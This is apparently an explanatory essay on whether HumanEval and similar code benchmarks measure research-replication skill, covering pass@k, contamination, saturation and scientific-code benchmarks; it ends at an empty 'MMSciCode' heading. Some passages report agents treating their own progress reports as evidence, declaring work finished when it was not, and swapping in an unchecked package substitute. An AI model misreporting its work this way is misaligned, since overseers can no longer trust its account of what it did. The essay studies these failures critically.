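# Do code-generation benchmarks such as HumanEval measure the skills needed for research replication?

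## What research replication asks for and how code benchmarks score

HumanEval is a benchmark, a set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. OpenAI published its 164 programming problems in 2021 to measure how well language models write short Python functions. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue or answer the text it receives. Replicating research means using a study's written description to rebuild its system or analysis, then checking whether the reported results come out again. Language models now attempt both kinds of work. A HumanEval score is much easier to obtain than a replicated study, so it is tempting to treat the score as a sign that a model can replicate research.

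A HumanEval-style problem gives the model a function's name, its inputs and a short description, such as "Given a list of words, return those that occur more than once, in the order in which they first appear." A solution to this example takes about six lines of Python.

*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) draws 100 tasks from recent machine learning papers. One of these papers introduces SharpZO, a method for adapting models that handle images and text together. SharpZO uses only the model's outputs, without the backward calculation that training normally relies on. The paper reports 79.42% accuracy on EuroSAT, a collection of satellite photographs, after adapting one version of the image-and-text model CLIP with 16 labelled examples per category. An AI system receives the paper and whatever the authors released, and has to reproduce that accuracy, within a stated tolerance,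 in an experiment it runs itself.

### From code to a score

A benchmark like HumanEval gives the model a prompt that describes a problem, and the model writes code in reply. A script then runs the code against unit tests, which each give the function an input and compare its output with the expected one. For the function above, a test might pass in "tea, salt, tea" and expect "tea". The model solves a problem if its code passes every test, and the basic score is the share of problems solved. No person has to read the code, and two laboratories that test the same answers should get the same result.

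That convenience depends on people first writing a description complete enough to have one right answer, choosing the software in which the code will run, and writing the tests. Harder coding benchmarks work the same way. Salunkhe and colleagues point out that in SWE-bench (repairs to real open-source software) and Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks), the goal, the environment and the check are settled before the model starts. Replication starts earlier, with choosing an experiment that would establish the claim and building an environment that can run it.

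A unit test also covers only the inputs its writer thought to try. For a function that picks out repeated words, this is usually enough. The dangerous mistake in research code is a semantic error, where the program runs and prints a believable number but doesn't follow the method in the paper. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun et al., 2026), a survey of AI systems for research, lists such errors among the central difficulties of automated experiments. A replicator rarely has an expected output for each component, only the paper's final results.

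In the simplest coding tests, the model answers once and gets no feedback on whether its code ran. An agent is a model that uses tools in a loop, reading files, running commands, checking the output and trying again. The software that gives the model its tools, instructions and memory is the harness, sometimes called a scaffold. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) describes the harness as the interface between a model, which only takes in and puts out text, and an environment in which actions change something. The paper's own harness is deliberately small, with five tools for editing files, reading files, listing folders, searching text and running commands.

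The harness can make a large difference. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) reports that agents given only a prompt often stopped partway through a paper, lost track of which claim came next, or treated their own progress reports as evidence. Its harness addressed these problems by keeping records in files and running checks on them. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues had agents rebuild social-science analyses, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did better in one harness than in two others. A replication score therefore measures a model and a harness together. Salunkhe and colleagues used a simple loop with no model-specific guidance, because an elaborate harness would favour the models it was tuned for. This makes the comparison fairer but may understate what a model could do with a better harness.

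### Three activities, two words

Researchers use "reproduction" and "replication" for at least three activities, and they disagree about which term applies to which. The first is running the original code on the original data to check whether it produces the published numbers. The second is writing new code from the paper's description, usually keeping the original data. The third is applying the method to new data to test whether the finding holds outside the original sample.

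The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), a report that the US Congress requested, uses "reproducibility" only for work with the same data and code, and "replicability" only for studies that gather their own data. New code written for the original data fits neither definition. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computing, bases its definitions on whose code is used. ACM awards badges to papers, and its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped the meanings of "Results Reproduced" and "Results Replicated", so a paper that earned a "Results Replicated" badge in 2019 would now earn "Results Reproduced". *A Framework for Evaluating Reproducibility and Replicability in Economics*, by the economists Dreber and Johannesson (2023), has the most detailed classification of the three, with five types. One of them, robustness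 reproducibility, is about whether a result holds under other reasonable analyses of the same data.

| | Authors' code and data | New code from the description | New data |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Academies | reproducibility | no separate term | replicability |
| ACM, since 2020 | reproduced | replicated | no separate term |
| Dreber and Johannesson | computational reproducibility | recreate reproducibility | direct or conceptual replicability |
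| Usage from here on | rerunning | replication | replication with new data |

The last row holds even when a cited work uses a different term for the same thing. Kohler and colleagues, for example, call their task reproduction, although their agents never see the original code.

Agents may reproduce a study's numbers when they rerun its code but not when they replicate it without the code. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) tested whether two agents, Claude Code and Codex, could regenerate a table of results from a 2014 study by Brady and Finnigan. Given the original analysis code, both matched every number. Without it, Claude Code matched at most 1% of the numbers exactly and Codex at most 40%, and results varied widely between runs. The agents could still recover the study's substantive conclusions from the methods section alone. The test covered one table from one paper,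 so the size of the gap may not carry over to others.

Replication with new data also involves finding the data. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 39 published claims from the social and behavioural sciences. The agents designed and ran the analyses capably but struggled to find new data on the web. For about half of the claims, searching would not have helped because the human replicators had to run a new experiment.

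### The steps of a replication

*A Scientific Human-Agent Reproduction Pipeline* (2026) treats rebuilding a data analysis as translation from prose into code, with the paper ideally serving as a complete specification. When a paper meets that ideal, replicating it resembles solving a HumanEval problem with a very long prompt. Falck and colleagues instead regard a paper as a lossy compression of the research behind it, so gaps are normal and the replicator has to explore to fill them. The National Academies committee took a similar view of complex computations on large data, for which it judged a methods section insufficient.

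A replication breaks down into roughly seven steps.

1. Find the relevant passages. This takes purposeful reading of a long technical document. According to Kong and colleagues, papers scatter a method across prose, equations, pseudocode and side experiments. In *RECLAIM* the agent knows which result it has to reach but not the configuration that produced it, and has to dig that out of the paper.

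2. Fill in what is missing. The term for such gaps is underspecification, and closing them takes enough knowledge of a field's habits to guess well. Salunkhe and colleagues could read the computing time an experiment needed directly from the paper in only 20 of their 100 cases. People find this hard too: in a long-running effort by Edward Raff, which Salunkhe and colleagues cite, 162 of 255 papers yielded to replication without the authors' code.

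3. Write code in many connected parts. Loading the data, building the model, training it and measuring the result all have to fit together, which calls for design as well as correct lines. The original code for the 48 papers that Kohler and colleagues used averages 5,599 lines. That covers everything in a paper's package, and a single result needs less, but the distance from a six-line function is plain.

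4. Set up the environment. The replicator installs the right versions of the right software on a machine the authors never used, and needs to diagnose faults that have nothing to do with the science. On the *RECLAIM* cluster some packages had no ready-made build for the processors. MiniMax-M2.7, one of the models tested, failed on several papers for this reason. DeepSeek-V4-Flash rebuilt a missing package from source on one paper, and on another swapped in an unchecked substitute that cost it the result.

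5. Run the work within a budget. Here the skill is planning: what to run, at what scale, and when to stop. Falck and colleagues allow an hour and a seventh of one graphics processor per task, so the agent often has to shrink the experiment without losing the point of it. Under the looser budgets of *RECLAIM*, failed attempts used on average only 29% of the computing time available. Most of those agents gave up, or believed they had finished, with plenty left.

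6. Compare with the reported result. A careful replicator does this along the way, checking a rebuilt component against some number in the paper before spending hours of computing on it. The commonest agent error in *RECLAIM*, in 63 of 400 runs, was to write the method and check no part of it against the paper's figures.

7. Decide whether the result counts. This is a matter of scientific judgement, and the National Academies found no common standard for it. Salunkhe and colleagues fix a tolerance in advance. Kohler and colleagues give top marks to a number within 2% of the original. Nguyen and colleagues ask for a statistically significant effect in the same direction. Even a fixed tolerance leaves doubt: 76 of the *RECLAIM* runs carried out a faithful experiment and landed outside it, and without a human replication on the same machines nobody can tell the agent's mistakes from chance variation.

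A HumanEval-style problem tests a small version of the third step. The person who wrote the problem has already done the reading, filled in the missing details, prepared the environment and defined what counts as success.

### What a score is evidence for

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability that people take it to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers needed to test things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that people care whether a model can do the mathematics needed to file their taxes, while hardly anyone cares how it does on a particular mathematics benchmark. One component of construct validity is content validity, which is whether the tasks represent every important aspect of the ability. Judged by the list above,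 a test of short functions falls well short of covering what replication requires.

This doesn't make HumanEval a bad test of short functions. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, treat validity as a property of the conclusion drawn from a score. The same score can support a modest conclusion but not a more ambitious one. Generalizing from these problems to similar ones, then to other benchmarks, and then to the ability itself requires separate evidence at each step. Such evidence is often missing. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks. Reviewers who coded the same article agreed only moderately, so these percentages are approximate.

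Replication benchmarks also have a validity problem. Falck and colleagues observe that the more of the original work an agent receives, the easier its result is to grade and the less the task resembles replication. Asking an agent to run released code gives a clear result but tests a narrower ability. Asking it to rebuild a whole paper tests replication itself, but a person or another model then has to judge the attempt.

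Whether a coding benchmark predicts how well a model replicates research is a separate question from whether it predicts which models do so better. Suppose one model solves 95% of short functions and replicates 30% of papers, while another solves 85% and replicates 20%. The coding scores rank the two models correctly but are a very poor guide to how many papers either can replicate. In Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate*, relative scores can guide someone trying to improve a system, while deciding whether to rely on the system requires an absolute level of performance.

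The best-known evidence that model rankings carry over to new tests better than scores do comes from ImageNet, a benchmark for sorting photographs into categories. Freiesleben and Zezulka recount that when researchers rebuilt its test set using the original method, models scored about 11% to 14% worse but kept their ranking. This is limited support for applying code-benchmark rankings to research replication, because ImageNet and its copy pose the same task, whereas writing a function and replicating a study differ in most of the steps listed above. *Position* (2025), a paper on AI testing, adds that rankings stay stable only among models trained on the same data, a condition that competing companies' language models do not meet. Also, once the best models all score near a benchmark's maximum (saturation), their order on it means little.

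Even if models ranked in the same order on coding and replication tests, the reason would be unclear. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares model rankings across 56 benchmarks. The rankings on one social bias test matched those on reasoning tests more closely than those on other bias tests, which suggests that it may measure reasoning. Kearns points to another cause, model size. Larger models do better at most things, and in the results Kearns analysed, the capabilities that earlier statistical methods claimed to identify were often proxies for size. Coding and replication scores could rise together for that reason alone. The coding score would then help predict replication across models of very different sizes, but would be of little help in comparing two models of the same size if one had trained heavily on short programming problems.

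## HumanEval: what its 164 problems test

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, a language model OpenAI trained on Python code from GitHub, and HumanEval, the benchmark OpenAI made to test it. OpenAI later gave the name Codex to a coding agent. The 2021 model solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each, while GPT-3, OpenAI's general-purpose model at the time, solved none.

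### From prompt to test

Each problem consists of a function signature, a docstring, a reference solution and an average of 7.7 unit tests. The signature is the line of code that names the function and its inputs, and the docstring briefly describes what the function should do, often with an example or two. The model is given only the signature and docstring and writes the body of the function. A program then runs the result against the hidden tests in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty or malicious code can do no damage.

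In problem 58, the signature names a function `common` that takes two lists, and the docstring describes the output as the sorted, unique elements that the lists share. One line is enough for a correct solution:

```python
def common(l1: list, l2: list):
    return sorted(set(l1) & set(l2))
```

Here `set` removes duplicates, `&` keeps what both lists contain, and `sorted` puts the result in order. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, reprint some of the test inputs, including the pair [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2], for which the function should return [2, 3].

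Chen and colleagues wrote the problems by hand because Codex had trained on a large part of GitHub, which already contained solutions to many published exercises. They noted that more than ten public repositories held solutions to problems from the competition site Codeforces, one of the sources for an earlier benchmark, APPS.

Chen and colleagues ran the code, whereas most earlier evaluations had compared its text with the reference solution. They did so because two correct programs can look very different. When they applied a standard measure of text similarity to Codex's answers, wrong programs often scored higher than right ones.

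### The pass@k score

A language model picks its words partly at random, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and miss it on the next. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem passes all its tests. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues drew n attempts per problem (200 in their experiments), counted the c attempts that passed, and computed

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

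C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts that all failed. The fraction is therefore the chance that k attempts picked from the n all failed. The benchmark score is the average pass@k over all 164 problems.

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a problem and three pass. Its pass@1 is 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. Of the 252 ways to choose five of the ten attempts, 21 contain only failures, so its pass@5 is 1 − 21/252 ≈ 0.92.

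A simpler method raises the failure rate of 0.7 to the fifth power and subtracts the result from 1, which gives 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83. Chen and colleagues showed that this method gives too low a figure on average, because it can in effect count the same failed attempt more than once among the five. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, their own formula averages exactly 1 − (1 − p)^k, the true chance of at least one success in k new attempts.

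A high pass@k for large k is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt is right. Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on standalone functions, solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt. With 100 attempts per problem, it solved 77.5% at least once. When Chen and colleagues picked one of the 100 without using the tests, choosing the attempt to which the model gave the highest average probability, 44.5% were solved. Most of the benefit of extra attempts therefore depended on having the tests. A replicator has only the paper's reported results to check against, and each attempt may take hours of computing.

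### Longer chains of instructions

Chen and colleagues also ran the earliest test of long procedures in this setting. They wrote 13 simple text operations, such as converting a string to lowercase, removing every third character, or reversing the order of the words. Each operation had a one-line description and a one-line implementation. They then joined several descriptions into a docstring that fully specified a longer procedure without making any step harder.

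The pass rate of the largest Codex model fell by a factor of roughly two to three with each added operation. At that rate, five more operations would reduce it to between 1/32 and 1/243 of its original value. Chen and colleagues wrote that a programmer who can chain two operations should be able to chain any number, though they did not test any people.

Codex also made errors in matching operations to variables. One prompt gave it four numbers, with instructions to add 3 to one, subtract 4 from two others and return the product of all four. Its code left out one subtraction and multiplied only two of the numbers. The code ran without raising an error, and small semantic mistakes like this matter a great deal in replication.

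A methods section is also a long procedure, usually with harder steps and less complete instructions, so the experiment is relevant to replication. It is weak evidence about current models, though, because Codex was a 2021 model that wrote each function in one pass, without being able to run part of it and check the output.

Later results suggest that the weakness on multi-step problems shrank as models improved. Dai, Lu and colleagues (2024) wrote the 210 Python problems in *MHPP* and sorted them by type of difficulty. One type requires more than three steps of work or reasoning. GPT-3.5 solved 13.0% of these problems and 29.6% of the whole set, while the stronger GPT-4o solved 46.1% and 51.1%, respectively.

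### How hard the problems are

HumanEval has a reputation as a beginner's test, and Chen and colleagues, who created it, came close to describing it that way. They compared some of the problems to simple software interview questions. They also expected a strong student finishing an introductory computer science course to solve a larger share of the benchmark than Codex, which solved 28.8%, but this does not mean that a beginner could solve every problem. Caballar and Stryker (2026), in IBM's explainer *What is HumanEval?*, rate the tasks as easy to medium.

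The problems vary in difficulty. A single attempt by Codex had a 90% chance of correctly writing a function that adds 1 to every number in a list, a 17% chance for one that sums the odd numbers in even positions, and a 0.5% chance for one that undoes a simple letter-rotating code. Dai and colleagues classed 17.7% of HumanEval as basic, meaning string handling or arithmetic, and another 20.1% as tests of familiarity with Python that need little skill in it.

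The phrase "entry-level programmers" comes from *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021), which describes a companion benchmark, Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP). Its 974 tasks were designed for such programmers to solve. The task writers had a basic knowledge of Python, and half of the reference solutions are five lines or shorter. Unlike HumanEval, MBPP includes each task's three tests in the prompt.

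Even at this size, missing details hurt performance. Austin and colleagues had told the writers to make each description clear enough to code from without asking questions, but many were still vague, so the team edited part of the set by hand. On 100 tasks that existed in both versions, their largest model solved 63% of the originals and 79% of the edited ones, counting a task as solved if any of 80 attempts passed. Some edits also changed the tests, but 15 of the tasks with different outcomes had changes only to the wording, and in 11 of those the edit added detail. A typical addition was that the function should flatten a list before summing it. Papers leave out the same kind of detail, and replicators can't rely on someone else to supply it.

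The MBPP paper describes another error. The model sometimes solved a more common task that resembled the one it was given. When asked to form the largest possible number from a list of digits, it returned the largest digit. Research methods are often small changes to standard ones, so a replicator that implements the standard version will produce working code for the wrong experiment.

### Weak tests and wrong reference solutions

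ChatGPT's answer to problem 58 passed every HumanEval test. It sorted the shared elements and then converted the result to a set, which removes duplicates but does not preserve order. The small sets in the original tests happened to come out sorted. When Liu and colleagues ran the code with [6, 8, 1] as both lists, it returned the elements out of order.

HumanEval+ extends HumanEval to find such mistakes systematically. For each problem, ChatGPT wrote about 30 test inputs, and a program then produced many more by making small changes to these, such as dropping an item from a list or adding 1 to a number. This raised the average number of tests per problem from under 10 to 764. Each answer's output had to match that of a corrected reference solution.

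GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, so about one in seven of the solutions HumanEval had accepted failed the stricter tests. Two open models based on Code Llama that had scored no higher than ChatGPT on the original tests beat it on the new ones. Austin and colleagues had seen a similar drop, from 33 tasks solved to 29, when they wrote tougher tests for 50 MBPP tasks.

Liu and colleagues also found errors in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions, including ten with errors in their basic logic. One function for checking dates rejected 31 December 1999 because it lacked a pair of brackets.

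The repair worked because someone could write a correct version of each short function and compare outputs on hundreds of inputs. A replicator who already had a correct version of a paper's code would not need to rebuild it.

### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's problems or solutions in a model's training data. Writing HumanEval's problems by hand reduced this risk but couldn't remove it. *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models* (2024), by Riddell and colleagues, searched two large public training collections, the Pile and the Stack, for code similar to the reference solutions. *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (2024) cites the results as matches for 12.2% of HumanEval in the Pile and 18.9% in the Stack. The Pile was released in 2020, before OpenAI published HumanEval, so its matches must come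 from similar exercises that people had already solved in public.

Models did much better on problems when their training data contained similar solutions, and problem difficulty and length did not explain the difference. It is less clear whether such contamination also distorts comparisons between models. Riddell and colleagues removed the contaminated problems and found the ranking unchanged, but *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* found that rankings differed between contaminated and clean tests.

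MBPP has a larger problem, because its writers could consult the internet. In 2021, Austin and colleagues found little overlap with their own training data, with more than half the lines of the solution matching for 3.3% of the tasks. Dai and colleagues later ran a leakage detector that flagged 65.4% of the test set. Many of the tasks were on public websites such as GeeksforGeeks.

### Harder versions

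Xia, Deng and Zhang (2024) tested how much HumanEval scores depend on its particular problems. For *Top Leaderboard Ranking = Top Coding Proficiency, Always?*, they had GPT-4 rewrite the problems in several ways and checked the results by hand. One original problem is to count the vowels in a string. In a subtly altered version, only lowercase vowels count, which helps expose a model that has memorized the original. Other rewrites add constraints, combine two problems or supply helper functions. On the resulting benchmark, EvoEval, the scores of 51 models were on average 39.4% lower than on HumanEval. The drops ranged from 19.6% to 47.7%, which changed the rankings considerably.

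*HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) keeps each original problem and adds a harder one whose solution has to call the first function. This tests a small part of the skill needed to write research code, where functions depend on each other. The problems in MHPP (Dai and colleagues) are all new, with descriptions averaging 168 words and solutions averaging 15 lines.

| Version | Main change | Model | Score on HumanEval | Score on harder version |
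|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | about 80 times as many tests | GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% |
| EvoEval, "Difficult" set | extra constraints and steps | GPT-4 | about 85% | about 50% |
| HumanEval Pro | a second function that uses the first | o1-mini | 96.2% | 76.2% |
| MHPP | new, longer problems | GPT-4o | 91.0% | 51.1% |

Models score lower on harder problems, so the drops alone don't prove that they had memorized HumanEval. Part of the drop on HumanEval Pro also came from the unfamiliar format, since o1-mini's score rose from 76.2% to 84.8% when the prompt included one worked example.

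Yu and colleagues found stronger evidence by comparing models before and after instruction tuning, the stage of training in which a model learns to follow requests. For the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open coding model, this stage raised the HumanEval score by 26.8 points but the HumanEval Pro score by only 8.5. Most of the improvement on short functions did not carry over to tasks one step more complicated. The models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier, so current models' scores may drop much less on the harder tasks.

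### Saturation

The best models now solve nearly all of HumanEval. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI programming, reports that leading models score 95% or higher on both HumanEval and MBPP, and attributes most of the remaining errors to faults in the datasets. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) reports that the best single model scores 97.4% on the Python part of HumanEval-X, which extends the benchmark to several programming languages. That leaves about four of the 164 problems unsolved. The two works disagree about MBPP, where *The Capability Frontier* reports a best score of only 86.2%.

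With scores this close to the maximum, a two-point lead amounts to about three problems. Small differences in pass@1 can still matter when a model has to be right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tested 18 models on another set of easy tasks, and the top five scored between 96% and 98% with a single attempt. Small differences in that score became large gaps in the chance of succeeding on all four of four attempts. Pass@k hides this unreliability because it counts a problem as solved if any of the k attempts succeeds.

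Replication code has many parts that all need to be right. If a program had 20 functions and a model wrote each correctly 97.4% of the time, the whole program would be correct about 59% of the time, assuming independent errors and no repairs. Agents do repair their code, so this isn't a forecast, but it shows that a model with near-perfect scores on single functions can still often fail on larger programs.

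### Which replication skills the format reaches

HumanEval tests only the coding step of a replication, and a little of the reading. The model has to write code that exactly matches a precise description, but the description is a few lines long and contains nothing irrelevant.

HumanEval doesn't test whether a model can fill in missing details, because its makers treated gaps as defects. When Chen and colleagues collected extra training problems for Codex, they had the model try each one 100 times and threw out any it never solved, judging them either ambiguous or too hard. This is sensible for automatic grading, since an unclear description can cause a good answer to be rejected, but it removes the situation a replicator faces in most papers. Chen and colleagues recognised the limitation and recommended testing models on increasingly high-level descriptions, where the model has to work out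 the detailed specification before writing the code.

The format also leaves out code that depends on other code. Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, describe CoderEval, a benchmark based on the observation that more than 70% of functions in real projects rely on something outside the function. Models that did well on standalone functions did markedly worse on functions with such dependencies.

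*Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (Rahman, Khatoonabadi and Shihab, 2025) reports a similar gap for classes, which are bundles of related functions and data. Seven models scored 84–89% on classes written for a benchmark, but 25–34% on classes from real projects. They did about equally well on code from before and after their training cutoffs, so memorization probably doesn't explain the gap. But the models wrote each class without seeing the rest of the project, so an agent that could read the surrounding files might do better.

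A high HumanEval score therefore shows that a model can write short, clearly specified functions. Replication requires that skill, but nearly all of the best models have it, so the score no longer helps to choose between them. The benchmark is still useful for comparing prompts and small models. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), for example, uses HumanEval+ to measure how the wording of a prompt affects the code. Small models' scores still differ enough to tell the models apart. Yu and colleagues report that the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder scored 70.7% with 1.5 billion parameters and 88.4% with 7 billion.

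A model that often fails on short functions will struggle with a program made of many, so a low HumanEval score is a warning. But a low score can also exaggerate a model's weakness. Before instruction tuning, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder scored 65.9% on HumanEval, 22.5 points behind the instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter version. On HumanEval Pro, where the functions had to work together, it was only 4.3 points behind.

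## Writing one function from a scientific paper: SciCode, ResearchCodeBench and MMSciCode

Several benchmarks keep HumanEval's one-function format and automatic tests but take the function from real research. Research functions are also longer and rely on other code, which accounts for a good part of models' low scores on these benchmarks. Comparing them with HumanEval scores therefore doesn't isolate how much harder scientific content makes the task.

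### SciCode: research problems in steps

*SciCode* (Tian, Gao and colleagues, 2024) contains 80 problems from 16 subfields of mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and materials science. The problems come from programs that scientists supplied from their everyday work, few of which had been public. The scientists split the problems into 338 steps, each of which is one Python function with its own description and tests. The median problem has three steps and the longest has fifteen.

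One problem concerns the Haldane model, a 1988 description of electrons on a honeycomb lattice that contributed to the 2016 Nobel Prize in Physics. The first function builds a 2×2 matrix, the Hamiltonian, which determines the energies an electron can have at a given momentum. The second uses that matrix to compute the Chern number, a whole number that classifies the material's electronic state. It divides the range of momenta into a grid and adds up a contribution from every square:

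c = (1 / 2πi) Σ F(k)

Here F(k) is the logarithm of the phase factor accumulated around the square at momentum k. The third function repeats the calculation for many values of two parameters and returns a table of Chern numbers.

Besides input and output checks, the scientists wrote tests that compare the code with known results. For the Haldane model, the table has to agree with the original paper, where the Chern number is 1 for a positive phase φ and −1 for a negative one when the on-site energy m is zero. The diagonal of the matrix contains the term m − 2t₂ sin φ Σ sin(k·b). If a model writes a plus sign instead of the minus, the program still runs and returns whole numbers, but at m = 0 they all have the wrong sign. Writing a test that catches this error takes some knowledge of the physics. Replicators also check code against published results, so in this respect SciCode is closer to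 replication than HumanEval.

A model solves a problem only if every step and the finished program pass. In the standard setting, it gets no scientific explanation and has to build on its own earlier steps, including any mistakes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the ten models that Tian and colleagues tested, solved 26.0% of the steps but only 4.6% of the problems, or three of the 65 in the test set. GPT-4o solved one problem. Three independent steps at 26% each would all succeed less than 2% of the time, so most of the drop from the step score to the problem score comes from having to get several steps right.

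Those models are now more than two years old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. A second experiment by Tian and colleagues is more useful because it separates missing knowledge from other causes of failure. They gave the models background text that scientists had written for each step. For the Haldane matrix, the text gives every term as a formula. With this text, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 35.4% of the steps, up from 26.0%, and 12.3% of the problems, up from 4.6%. The gain in steps equals about one in eight of those it had failed without the text. It still failed nearly two thirds of all steps, which suggests that turning formulas into working code was the greater difficulty.

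SciCode's problems are almost fully specified. A scientist from a different field read each description to check that it contained everything a solver would need, including physical constants. The scientists also revised problems when GPT-4's attempts exposed an ambiguity, treating gaps as errors to fix, as HumanEval's makers did.

### Putting back a missing function

Other benchmarks start with a published paper and the code its authors released. Researchers delete the body of one function, and the model has to write it again from the paper. Tests then compare the new function's output with the original's.

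Hua, Hua and colleagues, in *ResearchCodeBench*, made 212 such tasks from 20 machine learning papers from 2024 and 2025. The model receives the paper and the surrounding code in a single prompt, with the gap marked. The models handled basic Python syntax correctly, but most of their errors were semantic, meaning the code did not match the intended algorithm. On a subset of especially hard tasks, the best model solved 33% with one attempt at each.

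Hua and colleagues also ran the tasks without the paper and found that performance fell more for the larger and more capable models. They take this as a sign that these models work from the scientific description and don't just recall code. The result also suggests that models differ in how well they read a paper.

Thirteen of the 20 papers came out after the training cutoff of every model tested, and scores dropped sharply on those thirteen. The obvious explanation is contamination among the older papers, but newer papers may also rest on ideas absent from the training data, which would make them harder even without memorization. Rahman and colleagues found no such drop for classes from ordinary software projects, so the training cutoff seems to matter more for research code. Performance on replicating a new paper is likely to be nearer the lower scores.

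### Access to the surrounding code

*SciReplicate-Bench* (Xiang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) has 100 tasks, each with ten test cases, drawn from 36 papers on language processing that appeared in 2024. In the simplest setting, the model sees only the function's signature and the passage that describes the algorithm. Xiang and colleagues then added a "paper agent" that could search the rest of the paper and the works it cites, and a "code agent" that could run code and search the project's files and the web. The last column below averages their results over eight models and model settings.

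| What the model could use | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Passage and signature only | 7% | 5.4% |
| Also the rest of the paper and its references | 5% | 4.8% |
| Also the project's files, the web and a way to run code | 32% | 21.0% |
| All of these | 39% | 23.5% |

The best result on the benchmark is 39%. Searching the paper made no difference on its own, but once the model could also see the code, the search raised scores by an average of 2.5 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model in the test, gained seven points. This fits Hua and colleagues' finding that stronger models make better use of a paper.

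The code agent helped so much because most answers written without it didn't run. About 80% failed with what Xiang and colleagues call syntax errors, compared with 25% of those written with both agents. Most of the remaining errors came from misusing the project's own functions. A model that has never seen a project's files has to guess what its helper functions are called and what they return, so the 5.4% reflects missing information at least as much as missing skill.

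The same models seemed to understand the algorithms fairly well. Xiang and colleagues had them add comments explaining the reasoning behind each part of their code, then used GPT-4o to match those comments with the steps of the authors' version. The average score was 0.73 out of 1 in the plainest setting, where only about one answer in twenty passed the tests. The comment score is lenient, since a comment can describe a step correctly even when the code below it is wrong. Still, the gap suggests that a model can often outline a method that it cannot implement.

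The reasoning model o3-mini, which works through a problem at length before answering, made poor use of its tools. Across its three settings, it opened project files an average of 25 times over the whole benchmark, compared with about 210 for the other models. It also improved by only 13 points with tools, while the others improved by 21. Xiang and colleagues call this overthinking. In a replication, the equivalent mistake would be to reason out a detail instead of looking it up in an available file or cited paper.

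### Details that papers leave out

Xiang and colleagues compared every passage with the authors' code and listed what the passage had omitted. They sorted the omissions into four kinds:

- Settings, such as the batch size, a threshold or the measure of distance between two points.
- Numerical safeguards, such as adding a small constant before taking a logarithm or handling a division by zero.
- Common modelling practice, such as how to split the data or format the input.
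- Programming strategy, such as when to stop early or what to keep in memory.

A careful reader can often find the settings elsewhere in the paper or in the project's files. The other three kinds require knowing how people in the field usually write such code.

When the researchers added the missing information to the prompt, DeepSeek-V3's score rose from 22% to 47%, but GPT-4o-mini's rose only from 17% to 22%, and o3-mini's, on its lowest setting, from 18% to 22%. Xiang and colleagues conclude that missing or inconsistent descriptions are a key barrier to this kind of work. Their evidence is strong for only one of the three models. The other two probably made too many other mistakes for a complete description to help much.

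Omissions also affect what the tests measure, because the authors' code counts as the right answer. A function that follows the paper will fail if the authors' code departs from it, though such contradictions were much rarer than omissions. Two valid versions of the same algorithm can also produce slightly different outputs, for instance when one calls a library's loss function and the other computes the loss by hand. Some failures are therefore not mistakes that a replicator would worry about.

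Someone who gets stuck on a paper may ask a colleague or its authors for help. *RECODE-H* (Miao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested how much similar help benefits models, using 102 tasks from research papers and their code. After each failed attempt, the model received feedback and could try again, for up to ten rounds. The feedback came from another language model, o4-mini, which played a researcher with access to the correct code. At the lowest level of feedback, the model learned only that its code had failed and could read the error log. Higher levels added a description of the error, its cause and instructions for correcting it, and the highest level included the correct code.

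GPT-5 solved 30 of the tasks without feedback and 73 with the fullest feedback, while DeepSeek-V3.1 went from 11 to 72. The gap between the models almost disappeared once the feedback explained what the paper meant and supplied the code, so it probably came from how well each model read the paper and filled in what was missing. This fits the error analysis by Miao and colleagues, in which misread instructions and gaps in domain knowledge caused more failures than syntax errors or trouble fitting the code into the project. Even with the answer in the feedback, GPT-5 failed 29 tasks. Some of those tasks may have flawed tests, or the model may have been unable to make correct code work inside an unfamiliar project.

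### MMSciCode

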